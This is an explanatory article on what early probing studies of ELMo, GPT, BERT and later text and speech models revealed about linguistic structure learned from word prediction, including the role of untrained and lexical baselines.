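# What early probing of language models showed about structure learned from prediction

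## The claim, the models and the method of probing

Probing tests what information a trained neural network carries in its internal numbers. A language model turns each word of a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for the word from earlier ones, and this vector is the layer's representation of the word. To probe the model, a researcher trains a second, much smaller program, called the probe, to predict a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun, from the representation alone. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the property is decodable from the representation.

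In 2018 and 2019, researchers probed three new language models, ELMo, GPT and BERT, and recovered parts of speech, parse trees and semantic roles (who did what to whom). Nobody had given the models these labels. Their training was self-supervised, which means they learned to predict words using the text itself as the source of correct answers. Many researchers concluded that learning to predict words builds structured knowledge of language. Later work extended this conclusion to knowledge of the world that language describes.

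### The claim and its parts

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) suggested an early version of the claim, that a language model learns tasks such as judging sentiment or answering questions because those abilities help it predict text. The researchers tested this with simple tricks. To classify a film review, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. Scores on these tests rose steadily during training. This is decent evidence about the model's output, but it doesn't show what the representations contain, which researchers later used probes to investigate.

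They fill it only partly. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, sets out a broad hypothesis, that a model has developed a notion of some linguistic property without supervision and encodes it in order to do its own task better. This is hard to test directly. What probing papers test is narrower: the representations have features that predict the property, that a particular family of functions can get at after a particular kind of training on a particular dataset, that carry over to unseen examples, and that beat a baseline. A model could pass the narrow test while the broad hypothesis is false. The property might be there by accident, or the model might make no use of it. So the claim is easier to judge in pieces:

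- Is the property decodable at all?
- Does training add it? A probe that knows only which word it is looking at can already label "the" correctly every time. A fair test therefore needs a lexical baseline, the score a probe reaches from vectors that ignore context, and also an untrained baseline, from a network of the same design with random weights.
- Is prediction the cause, or would some other training task, such as translation, have done as well?
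- Does the model use the property, in the sense that its own output depends on it? Early work largely took the answer for granted, as Belinkov observes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method.
- Does any of this reach beyond grammar, to a world model, an internal representation of the state of the things the text is about?

### Two ways of predicting words

Take the sentence "Anna sold the car because she needed money." In next-word prediction the model receives "Anna sold the car because she" and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then nudges the network's weights so that "needed" gets a higher probability. The same thing happens at every position in the sentence. Formally, the model splits the probability of a text t₁, …, t_N into a product of next-word guesses,

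p(t₁, …, t_N) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_{N−1}),

and training maximises the sum of the logarithms of these factors. (The units are really tokens, which may be pieces of words, but "word" will do here.) One consequence matters for probing. A model that reads from left to right computes its representation of "car" before it gets to "because she needed money", so nothing in the second half of the sentence can affect that vector.

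Masked-word prediction hides a word and has the model predict it from the words on both sides. In "Anna ___ the car because she needed money", the words after the blank make "sold" a better guess than "bought". From "Anna" alone, "sold" would be nearly impossible to guess. The word has to be hidden because, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018), each word in a many-layered network that reads in both directions could otherwise indirectly "see itself", making the prediction trivial. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. Because the blank marker never appears when the model is later used, the procedure replaces only 80% of these tokens with the marker, replaces 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged.

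### Four contextual encoders

Older methods, such as the widely used GloVe, gave each word one fixed vector, while a contextual encoder gives a word a vector that depends on the words around it. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) illustrate the difference with the word "play" in *Deep contextualized word representations*. Its nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors are a mix of "playing", "game", "players" and "football". With their own model, ELMo, the vector for "play" in a sentence about a spectacular baseball play is closest to the one in a sentence about a player's all-round excellent play. The vector in a sentence about a Broadway play is closest to the one in a sentence about actors in a successful play.

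Four such encoders matter for the early probing work.

CoVe is the oldest of these models. In *Learned in Translation*, McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) trained a network to translate English into German, using about 7 million sentence pairs for the largest version, and kept the half that reads the English. That half is a two-layer LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. The training was supervised because human translations served as the correct answers.

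ELMo consists of two LSTM language models that run in opposite directions over the same sentence. One predicts the next word and the other predicts the previous word, and ELMo joins their vectors end to end. Peters and colleagues trained it on roughly 30 million sentences. It has three layers to probe: a bottom layer that ignores context and two layers above that use it.

GPT is a transformer, a design in which each position in the text can draw directly on other positions instead of relying on a running memory. In GPT, each position can draw only on positions to its left. Radford and colleagues gave the model 12 layers and trained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books.

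BERT is also a transformer, and it uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts. Devlin and colleagues built one version with 12 layers and 110 million weights, to match GPT in size, and another with 24 layers and 340 million weights. They trained both on a collection of books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in total. Besides predicting masked words, BERT was trained to classify whether one passage followed another in the corpus or came from elsewhere in it.

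Of the four models, only GPT was trained purely to predict the next word. A parse tree found in BERT is evidence about masked-word prediction, supplemented by a sentence-pairing task, though people often cite the early probing results as showing what next-word prediction does. Comparisons between the models don't isolate the effect of the training task very well either. Even the closest pair, GPT and the smaller BERT, differ in reading direction and training text as well as in what they were trained to predict.

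### What the probes look for

The properties come from linguistics, and the sentence about Anna's car has all of the main ones.

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as noun for "car", verb for "sold" and determiner for "the". A dependency tree links every word in a sentence except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In "Anna sold the car because she needed money", the root is "sold". "Anna" depends on "sold" as its subject and "car" as its object, and "the" depends on "car". The verb "needed" also depends on "sold", and "because", "she" and "money" depend on "needed".

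Semantic roles record who did what to whom. Anna is the seller and the car is the thing sold. They would keep those roles in "The car was sold by Anna", where the car is the grammatical subject, so semantic roles are distinct from grammatical ones. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, here "Anna" and "she".

Some of these properties take a good deal more context to identify than others. One could label most parts of speech correctly from a list of English words and their usual classes, but working out that "she" refers to Anna requires the surrounding text. A high score therefore means much less for parts of speech than for coreference.

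### How a probe works

Peters and colleagues probed ELMo using *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank, in which every word has a hand-checked label from a set of 45 parts of speech.

The first step is to freeze the model, so that none of its weights can change any more. The researcher then runs the labelled sentences through it and stores the vector h that a chosen layer produces for each word. In ELMo that vector has 1,024 numbers. Next comes the probe, which in the linear case computes

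softmax(Wh + b).

W is a table with one row of weights for each label. Each row gives a weighted sum of the numbers in h, b shifts these sums, and the softmax function turns the 45 results into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, about 46,000 numbers in total, until the right labels get high probabilities. The researcher then scores the probe on sentences held back from its training. For a relation between two words, such as coreference, the probe usually takes information from both words as input and predicts a label for the pair.

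A probe on ELMo's first contextual layer tagged parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, and one on its second layer with 96.8%. Purpose-built taggers of the time reached 97.3% to 97.8%. The same probe on CoVe, which was trained on translation, got 93.3% and 92.8%. The gap may not be due only to ELMo's training on language modelling, because its LSTM layers have 4,096 units each against CoVe's 300, and it had more sentences to train on. Peters and colleagues also gave no lexical baseline next to these figures, so we can't tell from them how much of the 97.3% came from context.

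Why use such a simple probe? Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the reason when they introduced linear probes for image networks. Information theory has a rule, the data processing inequality, for any chain X → Y → Z in which Z depends on X only through Y:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so a deeper layer can never hold more information about the image than an earlier one. Yet linear probes did better the deeper they went. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 94% at the first block of layers to 31% at the last. The network was not adding information but rearranging it into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Alain and Bengio's illustration is a photograph of a lion next to the raw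 computer code of the same image file. The code leaves nothing out, and it would be no help at all to someone standing in front of the lion.

A probing result shows how accessible a property is to a particular kind of probe. Hewitt offers the analogy of a camera. Someone can train a powerful network to recognise objects in a camera's photographs, but this doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise them. Similarly, if a representation preserves the whole sentence, a strong enough probe can extract anything that could be extracted from the sentence itself. A linear probe reduces this risk, but it can still memorise which label goes with which word. Researchers later used control tasks, in which the labels are random, to measure this memorisation.

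### From Elman's network to the first probes

The idea that prediction produces grammatical categories is much older than BERT. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a 29-word vocabulary and trained a small network to predict each next word. The network had 150 hidden units and received its previous hidden state along with each new word. Elman coded each word as 30 zeros and a single one, whose position was different for each word, so the codes gave no information about which words were alike.

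After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, ran the sentences through again, and averaged the hidden vectors for each word. A clustering program arranged the 29 averages in a tree by similarity. The tree separated nouns from verbs. It divided the verbs further by whether they take an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans apart from animals. Elman also replaced "man" throughout with a new word, "zog", and ran the network without further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

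The "zog" result also gives a reason for doubt. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words before it. Tony Plate, a computer scientist, had warned Elman that because nouns tend to follow similar words, averaging could pull their vectors together even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual vectors, and no occurrence of a word ended up in another word's branch. This answers the objection about averaging, but it doesn't rule out that a network with random weights would produce a similar tree, and Elman did not report trying one.

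Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had used the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that its hidden states encoded the information about the path so far that was relevant to predicting the next symbol. In both cases, the structure was in the sequences themselves. Elman acknowledged that nothing tied the categories to the real world, and he repeated James McClelland's comparison of the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

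Probing uses labels to test for a chosen property, so it can find one that clustering would miss, since clustering uses no labels and shows whatever dominates the vectors. Belinkov traces the practice to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. In 2016 and 2017, researchers extended it to translation networks and to sentence encoders, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, while Alain and Bengio developed it independently in image recognition.

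*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) is typical of this first wave. In it, Adi, Kermany and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover a sentence's length, the words in it and their order. They mainly studied an LSTM trained to reproduce its input. From its vectors, a probe could identify which of two words came first in up to 91% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They compared these vectors with the average of the word vectors in each sentence, which is the same for any word order.

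The averages did far better than expected. With them, the probe predicted sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with about 20% for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every word with a random one hardly changed this. The probe could infer a sentence's length from the size of its vector, because an average tends to be closer to zero when more vectors go into it. On word order, the probe reached 70% accuracy with the averages. Some English words usually come before others, so a probe that learns those patterns can often guess the order of two words from a vector that doesn't record it.

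## One network trained on four tasks

ELMo's lead over CoVe in part-of-speech tagging could have come from its training task, its larger layers or its larger body of text. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tried to separate these causes by training LSTMs of nearly the same design on the same kind of text but on different tasks. Their most surprising result came from probing a network with random weights.

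### The tasks and the tests

The four training tasks were:

- Language modelling. The main version was two-directional, pairing separate forward and backward models as ELMo does.
- Translation from English to German.
- Skip-thought, in which the network reads a sentence and produces a neighbouring sentence from the same text.
- Autoencoding, in which the network reads a sentence and reproduces it.

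In the last three tasks, one LSTM reads the sentence and another writes the output. Zhang and Bowman probed only the LSTM that reads. Every network had two layers and represented each word as a vector of 1,000 numbers. The text came from a news translation contest and included 5 million English-German sentence pairs and about 58 million more sentences in English alone. The training sets held 1, 5, 15 or 63 million sentences, and only the two smallest could be used for translation.

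The probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe. The first test was labelling words with 45 parts of speech. The second was supertagging, which gives each word a label from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) that shows what the word combines with. In "Anna sold the car", the label of "sold" is (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes a noun phrase (NP) on its right and then another on its left to make a sentence (S). In "The car sold quickly", "sold" has no object, so its label is S\NP. A part-of-speech tagger labels "sold" as a past-tense verb in both sentences.

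The data contains 1,327 different supertags, and a correct sequence of them comes close to a full parse. Supertagging also depends much more on context than part-of-speech tagging does. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent label is right 89.9% of the time for parts of speech and 71.6% for supertags.

### Language models came out ahead

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on the best layer of each network. For the last two columns, Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on only 1% of the labelled sentences, which is a few hundred.

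| Network (training sentences) | Part of speech, all labels | Supertags, all labels | Part of speech, 1% of labels | Supertags, 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-directional language model (63 million) | 96.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 83.9 |
| Two-directional language model (1 million) | 96.4 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 82.8 |
| Translation (5 million) | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought (63 million) | 95.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
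| Forward-only language model (63 million) | 95.4 | 84.9 | 93.3 | 76.2 |
| Autoencoder (63 million) | 91.8 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 68.6 |
| Untrained | 93.8 | 85.4 | 79.5 | 62.0 |
| Most frequent label for the word | 89.9 | 71.6 | 81.8 | 62.3 |

Bidirectional language models trained on 1 million sentences beat translation models trained on 5 million, and they beat the skip-thought models and autoencoders at every training size up to 63 million. When the probe is trained on all the labels, the lead over translation is less than half a point on either test, which is weak evidence without repeated training runs. The result is more believable because the ranking stays the same and the gap widens when the probe has fewer labels.

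The autoencoders learned to copy their input almost perfectly, yet with all the labels even the best of them scored below the untrained network on both tests. A network can copy a sentence without learning how its words relate, so training on a lot of text isn't enough. Skip-thought improved with more text, rising from 84.4% to 90.3% on supertags as its training text grew from 1 million to 63 million sentences, with no sign of levelling off. Its poor results may partly reflect how slowly it learns.

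Zhang and Bowman point out another possible reason for the language models' success. Language models and both tests have one target for each word, while the other networks get their feedback through a second LSTM that generates a whole sentence. Language modelling may lead a network to store syntax word by word, where a tagging probe can find it, without teaching it more syntax overall.

The forward-only model matters most for claims about next-word prediction, because it's the only one of these networks trained solely on that task. It trailed the two-directional models by about 2 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. Because it reads from left to right, its vector for "sold" can hold only a prediction about whether an object will follow. The model may well encode the role of "sold" a word or two later, but that information would then be in the vectors of later words, which this probe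 doesn't use.

With all the labels, the forward-only model scored slightly below the untrained network on supertags, 84.9% to 85.4%. The comparison puts the forward-only model at a disadvantage because the untrained network reads in both directions, and Zhang and Bowman did not report an untrained forward-only network. Still, the main result is about models that predict words in both directions, so it can't be applied to GPT without further evidence.

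### Why an untrained network scores so well

The untrained network came within 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. If Zhang and Bowman had left out this comparison, 93.8% accuracy on parts of speech would have looked like good evidence of learned grammar.

Their explanation is that the probe memorised word combinations and their labels. An LSTM with random weights still mixes each word's vector with those of the words around it, always in the same way. Given enough labelled sentences, the probe can therefore learn that the vector for "sold" followed by "the" usually goes with the label (S\NP)/NP. When the probe is trained on only a few hundred sentences, most combinations in the test set are new to it, and memorisation stops working. The untrained network's accuracy then fell below the most-frequent-label baseline, clearly on parts of speech and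 very slightly on supertags. The language models lost far less accuracy.

To test the explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a nearby word. For example, given the vector for "NLP" in "I love NLP", a probe had to identify the word two places earlier. The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Every trained network did worse on this test than the untrained ones. Training had removed some information about nearby words but improved tagging, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from a better record of neighbouring words.

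This is strong evidence about the trained networks but less direct evidence about the untrained one, because it shows only that the probe had the information it needed to memorise, not that it relied on that information. Later researchers measured memorisation with control tasks, using a score called selectivity, and others repeated the comparison between trained and untrained networks on ELMo.

Some patterns across layers also appear without training. In the untrained network, as in nearly all the trained ones, parts of speech were easier to read from the first layer than from the second. The second layer was worse than the first for identifying adjacent words but better for more distant ones. Depth alone seems to make a vector reflect a wider stretch of text.

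That complicates a result from the same year. In *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) probed LSTMs trained separately on parsing, semantic role labelling, translation and language modelling. The probes predicted a word's part of speech and the labels of the first, second and third phrases above it in the parse tree. For the third phrase, accuracy was 64% with the language model and 72% with the network trained to parse, compared with 45% for always guessing the most frequent label. Blevins et al. concluded that deeper layers capture higher levels of syntax. But they didn't test an untrained network, and in the language model, accuracy for all four properties peaked at the same layer. The networks also had different designs and training texts, so the scores can't be used to rank the training tasks.

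### Random encoders and later comparisons

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built sentence vectors by passing pretrained word vectors through random networks. They compared these with vectors from two well-known trained encoders on ten tasks, such as classifying sentiment. InferSent, which had learned from sentence pairs labelled by people, beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. A skip-thought model scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors.

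These random encoders used word vectors trained on text, which explains why training the encoder itself made more difference on some tasks than on others. A random network identified the tense of the main verb with 87% accuracy, and a random method that ignored word order came within a point of that. In detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the best random encoder scored 63% and skip-thought 69%, where guessing gives 50%.

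Newer models also produce high scores with random weights. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, probes reached 94% on Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion weights, and 84% on the same network before training. *SAEBench* mainly tests sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into many separate features. Researchers often judge these features by having a language model explain them and then scoring the explanations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores were similar for trained and randomised transformers.

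The training task may matter less in transformers. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained versions of BERT on the same text with five different tasks, some of them deliberately odd. In one, the network had to add up the character codes of a hidden word and give the remainder after dividing by five. This version averaged 76.1% over nine probing tests, almost the same as the 76.4% for masked-word prediction. They took such results to mean that the data and model size may matter more than the task.

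The remainder depends entirely on which word is hidden, so a network that can guess the word can also guess the remainder. The remainder task may therefore be an indirect form of word prediction. The network trained on random labels is a better test, because those labels offer nothing to learn. It averaged 67.3% with 12 layers, well behind masked-word prediction, but 72.2% with eight layers, only 2 points behind. The eight-layer result seems to count against crediting prediction. But the probes were trained on 100,000 labelled sentences, and even untrained networks can score well with that much data. The study gives no untrained score for the eight-layer network, so we can't tell how much of the 72.2%, if any, came from training.

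Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, came closer to repeating the original comparison with transformers. They found that whether language modelling or translation worked better depended on the network's design. Among networks with one half for processing input and another for producing output, the one trained on translation scored 92% on English parts of speech, the best result overall, and the one trained to repair damaged text scored 79%. Among single-stack networks, next-word prediction scored 69%, a mixture of language modelling and translation 63%, and masked-word prediction 38%.

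Li and colleagues trained each network only once and probed only the last layer. The masked-word network's score rose from 38% to 96% when they adjusted all of its weights instead of only the probe's, so a low probing score can mean that a property is hard for the probe to extract rather than missing. The two kinds of prediction may also work well together. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), which matched size and data, found that next-word training followed by masked-word training used data efficiently and gave strong representations.

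### Speech models

Recorded speech isn't already divided into words as text is, so models trained on raw recordings are a harder test of how much structure prediction can produce. The two most studied, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, learn by predicting labels for hidden stretches of sound from the sound on both sides. Each label stands for a cluster of similar sounds, which the system forms without human transcripts.

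*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) checked whether distances between a network's vectors matched distances in linguistic descriptions. For vowels, the correlation was 0.75 in a network trained on English and 0.2 in an untrained one. The same network did poorly when trained on music or environmental noise, which is a better baseline than random weights.

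On syntax, the English network scored 0.76, close to the 0.82 of a large text model. The networks trained on other sounds also scored fairly high, because a chain that links each word to the next already resembles many parse trees. Only the English-trained networks matched the true tree better than the chain did. On word meanings, however, the music and noise networks scored in about the same range as the English ones, so most of the apparent knowledge of meaning was knowledge of sound.

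A probe could likewise identify "cat" from its three sounds without the network representing it as a word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) subtracted the part of each vector that a linear model could predict from the current speech sound. At the best layers, probes still identified the word with roughly 90% accuracy. Subtracting sequences of three sounds lowered accuracy more, but it stayed well above what those sequences alone would allow. The subtraction was imperfect, since a probe could still identify the current sound 28% of the time, compared with 12% for always guessing the most common sound. Even so, the word probe was using more than the current sounds.

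The speech work also suggests that HuBERT's second round of training matters more than its scoring rule. In the first round, a network predicts clusters of raw acoustic features. In the second, a new network predicts clusters of the first one's internal vectors. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, gave HuBERT the scoring rule of wav2vec 2.0 and found little change. The second round clearly strengthened the link between the later layers and word identity, but doubling the training of wav2vec 2.0 did not.

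De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, found the same with six networks trained on 831 hours of Dutch. Second-round networks did better than first-round networks on every linguistic measure, including syntax, even though the first-round vectors used as their targets were no better on syntax than a network trained on non-speech sounds. Syntax also emerged last in training. In one wav2vec 2.0 network, most linguistic scores passed the non-speech baseline after about 10,000 steps, parts of speech after 25,000 and parse trees after 50,000. Predicting more abstract units seems to teach more abstract structure, and a text model predicts words or pieces of words from the first training step.

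## Reading grammar and meaning from ELMo, GPT and BERT

Part-of-speech tags and supertags describe the grammar of single words, so testing for them does not show whether word prediction also teaches a model who did what to whom, or which expressions refer to the same person. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) tested CoVe, ELMo, GPT and BERT for both word-level grammar and these relations, using a method they called edge probing. They concluded that the models encode syntax better than meaning. Their results support this well for ELMo but less well for GPT and BERT.

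### Every task as a label on one or two spans

Taggers, parsers and coreference systems normally produce different kinds of output, which makes their scores hard to compare. Edge probing turns all of these tasks into one. The probe receives one or two spans, which are stretches of neighbouring words, and has to give the right label. The sentence "Anna sold the car because she needed money" gives these examples:

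- Part of speech: "car" → noun
- Constituents: "the car" → noun phrase
- Dependencies: "car", "sold" → object
- Entities: "Anna" → person
- Semantic roles: "sold", "the car" → thing sold
- Coreference: "Anna", "she" → yes

Two further tasks test meaning in more depth. Semantic proto-role labeling identifies finer properties of a participant in an event, such as whether Anna was aware of what she was doing, and several can apply at once. Relation classification identifies a real-world relation between two things, such as cause and effect.

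The probe first shrinks each word's vector to 256 numbers. It then takes a weighted average of the vectors inside each span, with weights it learns, to get one vector per span, r₁ and r₂. A small network with a hidden layer, written MLP, combines them:

P(label) = σ(W · MLP(r₁, r₂) + b).

The function σ turns each result into a probability between 0 and 1, so the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every label.

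The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. In both "Anna saw Ben" and "Ben saw Anna", the spans could be "saw" and "Anna". If each word had one fixed vector, the probe would get the same input for both sentences and could only predict Anna's more common role. To do better, it needs vectors for "saw" and "Anna" that already contain information about the rest of the sentence.

Tenney and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct labels that the probe found. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe that answered "no" to all 66 labels in the semantic role task would be right about 98% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

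Edge probing is easier than parsing in one respect, because the probe is given the phrase's location and only has to label it, while a parser also has to find the phrase.

### Larger gains for syntax than for meaning

The lexical baseline for ELMo applies the same kind of probe to ELMo's bottom layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters alone. For the full models, the probe could use a weighted mixture of all the layers. The table gives F1 scores.

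| Task | ELMo, no context | ELMo | Gain | GPT | BERT, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | +6.3 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | 69.1 | 84.6 | +15.4 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.4 | 93.9 | +13.6 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | +3.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | +16.0 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | +8.7 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
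| Proto-roles, first dataset | 80.1 | 84.8 | +4.7 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| Proto-roles, second dataset | 82.1 | 83.1 | +1.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Winograd coreference | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | 53.8 | 61.4 |
| Relations | 55.7 | 77.8 | +22.1 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| Average | 75.4 | 84.4 | +9.1 | 84.4 | 87.3 |

(Some gains differ by 0.1 from the scores shown because of rounding.)

ELMo's gains were largest on constituents, dependencies and semantic roles. The gain on semantic roles seems to reflect grammar as well as meaning, because most of it came from core roles, such as the seller and the thing sold, which are closely tied to subject and object. ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles and 8.8 on others, such as purpose and cause, although the lexical baseline was about the same for both.

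The pattern holds even after accounting for how much room each task left for improvement. ELMo closed about 69% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on dependencies and 50% on constituents, but only 35% on coreference and 24% and 6% on the two proto-role datasets. However, the proto-role datasets had only about 7,600 and 4,900 training examples, compared with 1.9 million for constituents, so the probe may not have had enough data to detect what ELMo encoded.

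Relations are an apparent exception, with the largest gain of all, but much of that gain can come from knowing which words are in the sentence. The word "caused", for example, indicates a cause-and-effect relation. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it closed more than 70% of the gap to ELMo.

In Winograd coreference, grammar alone doesn't determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", the reader has to work out who wants people to be happy. ELMo, GPT and the 12-layer BERT all scored close to 50, which is the level of guessing. The 24-layer BERT averaged 61.4 over five runs, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s, so the average is at best a hint that the larger model had picked up something.

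BERT's result on ordinary coreference is much firmer. The 24-layer version beat ELMo by 7.4 points, removing more than 40% of ELMo's errors, and the 12-layer version beat it by 6.3 points. This result also complicates the conclusion about syntax and meaning. Compared with their own context-free word vectors, the larger BERT gained 15.7 points on coreference and 15.2 on dependencies, and GPT gained 14.5 and 16.4. These two models were weak on proto-roles and Winograd sentences, but not on everything beyond grammar.

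GPT's average equals ELMo's, although GPT reads only from left to right. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training task, but the result shows that probes can decode a good deal of sentence structure from a model trained only to predict the next word.

### What a random network and a short window explain

Because Zhang and Bowman had found that untrained LSTMs score surprisingly well, Tenney and colleagues built a version of ELMo with its trained bottom layer intact and random weights in all the layers above. This network also beat the lexical baseline, but learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full ELMo's improvement over that baseline.

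The other baseline tests how far the useful context reaches. The probe again used context-free vectors, but it could combine each word's vector with those of its neighbours. A window of one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and ELMo, and two words on each side closed 79%. For constituents, the two-word window matched ELMo.

The 70% and the 72% aren't shares of the same whole. The window result shows that the tasks are mostly local, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model has worked out the structure of a whole sentence. It doesn't show that ELMo learned only about neighbouring words, because the window probe learned from labelled examples how to use the neighbours, whereas ELMo had built its vectors without any labels.

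Better evidence comes from words that are far apart. Tenney and colleagues sorted the dependency examples by the number of words between the two linked words. Scores for the window probes and the random network fell quickly as the distance grew, while ELMo's fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words with eight others between them. A two-word window around each linked word can't cover the middle of a gap that long, so ELMo's vectors must carry information from further away. The window probes also fell further short of ELMo on coreference, proto-roles and non-core roles. ELMo's gains on these tasks were smaller and seem to come mostly from distant words.

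### Linear probes on seventeen tasks

Because the edge probe has a hidden layer, it could be computing part of the answer itself. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) instead applied linear probes to single words or pairs of words, across seventeen tasks. They tested GPT, two sizes of BERT and three versions of ELMo.

On the tasks with earlier published results, the best layers of the original ELMo averaged 81.6 and those of the larger BERT averaged 85.1. Fixed GloVe vectors averaged 59.9, and the best earlier systems, each built for its own task, averaged 83.4. A linear probe on BERT beat those systems at detecting grammatical errors and at identifying the meaning of prepositions, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time.

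GPT did much worse here than in edge probing, averaging 75.0, partly because its training text was all in lower case, which makes names harder to recognise. Reading direction probably matters more. GPT trailed ELMo by almost 11 points on supertags, which the probe had to predict from a single word's vector, but by only 2 on naming the grammatical relation between two given words. As with Zhang and Bowman's forward-only model, GPT's vector for a word can't reflect what comes after it, so probes that see both words in a pair give GPT a fairer test.

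The linear probes also did poorly on several tasks. With ELMo, they scored 29.4 on grammatical errors, 67.5 on naming the third phrase above a word in the parse tree, and 38.7 on conjuncts, the items that a word like "and" joins. Either the vectors lacked the information or a linear probe was too weak to extract it. To find out which, Liu and colleagues tried two stronger probes, about equal in size. One had a hidden layer and took one word's vector at a time. The other was a small LSTM that also used the vectors of earlier words.

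For grammatical errors, the hidden layer raised the score to 47.5 and the LSTM to 48.9, so the information was in the word's own vector but not in linear form. For the third phrase up, the hidden layer scored 78.8 and the LSTM 85.0, so reading other words helped as well. On conjuncts, the hidden layer reached 55.1, and a much larger network that read the whole sentence in both directions reached 87.1. Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo doesn't capture the information needed for these two tasks. That seems right for any one word's vector but is too strong for ELMo as a whole, because the information could be spread over the vectors of several words.

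Coreference results can depend heavily on the test. Liu and colleagues found no real benefit from ELMo's contextual layers, which scored 71.3 and 68.5 compared with 73.0 for GloVe, while edge probing had shown a gain of 8.7 points. The edge probe was non-linear and took whole expressions as input instead of single words. The two studies also chose their negative examples differently. Both found that BERT outperformed ELMo, so that comparison is more reliable than any claim about how much coreference ELMo encodes.

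Liu and colleagues also tested whether prediction is the cause. They trained networks of ELMo's design on the text of the Penn Treebank, one to predict words and eleven others on tasks with human labels, such as supertagging. Probes on a mixture of layers averaged 66.5 for word prediction, 66.1 for each of the two best labelled tasks, and 54.4 for an untrained network. Probes of the word-prediction network did best on its bottom layer, which ignores context, so it had learned mostly about individual words. The released ELMo, trained on about 800 million words, averaged 78.9. Predicting words was barely better than learning from labels when the text was the same, but it needs no labels and so can use far more text.

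### Repeated examples in the test sets

If the word "Google" is always an organisation in the probe's training data, the probe can label it correctly in the test without using context. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, counted such cases in 17 datasets that the two earlier studies had used. In the main corpus for edge probing, a probe could get 98% of the part-of-speech examples right by memorising labels in this way. The share was 71% for entities, 45% for constituents and 32% for semantic roles. It was only 5% and 7% in the two proto-role datasets.

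They then removed these examples from the tests and found a much larger difference between BERT and an untrained copy. On parts of speech, a probe with a hidden layer had scored about 97% with BERT and 80% with the untrained network. Without the repeated examples, it scored 83% and 28%. On semantic roles, the scores without them were 80% with BERT and 51% with the untrained network.

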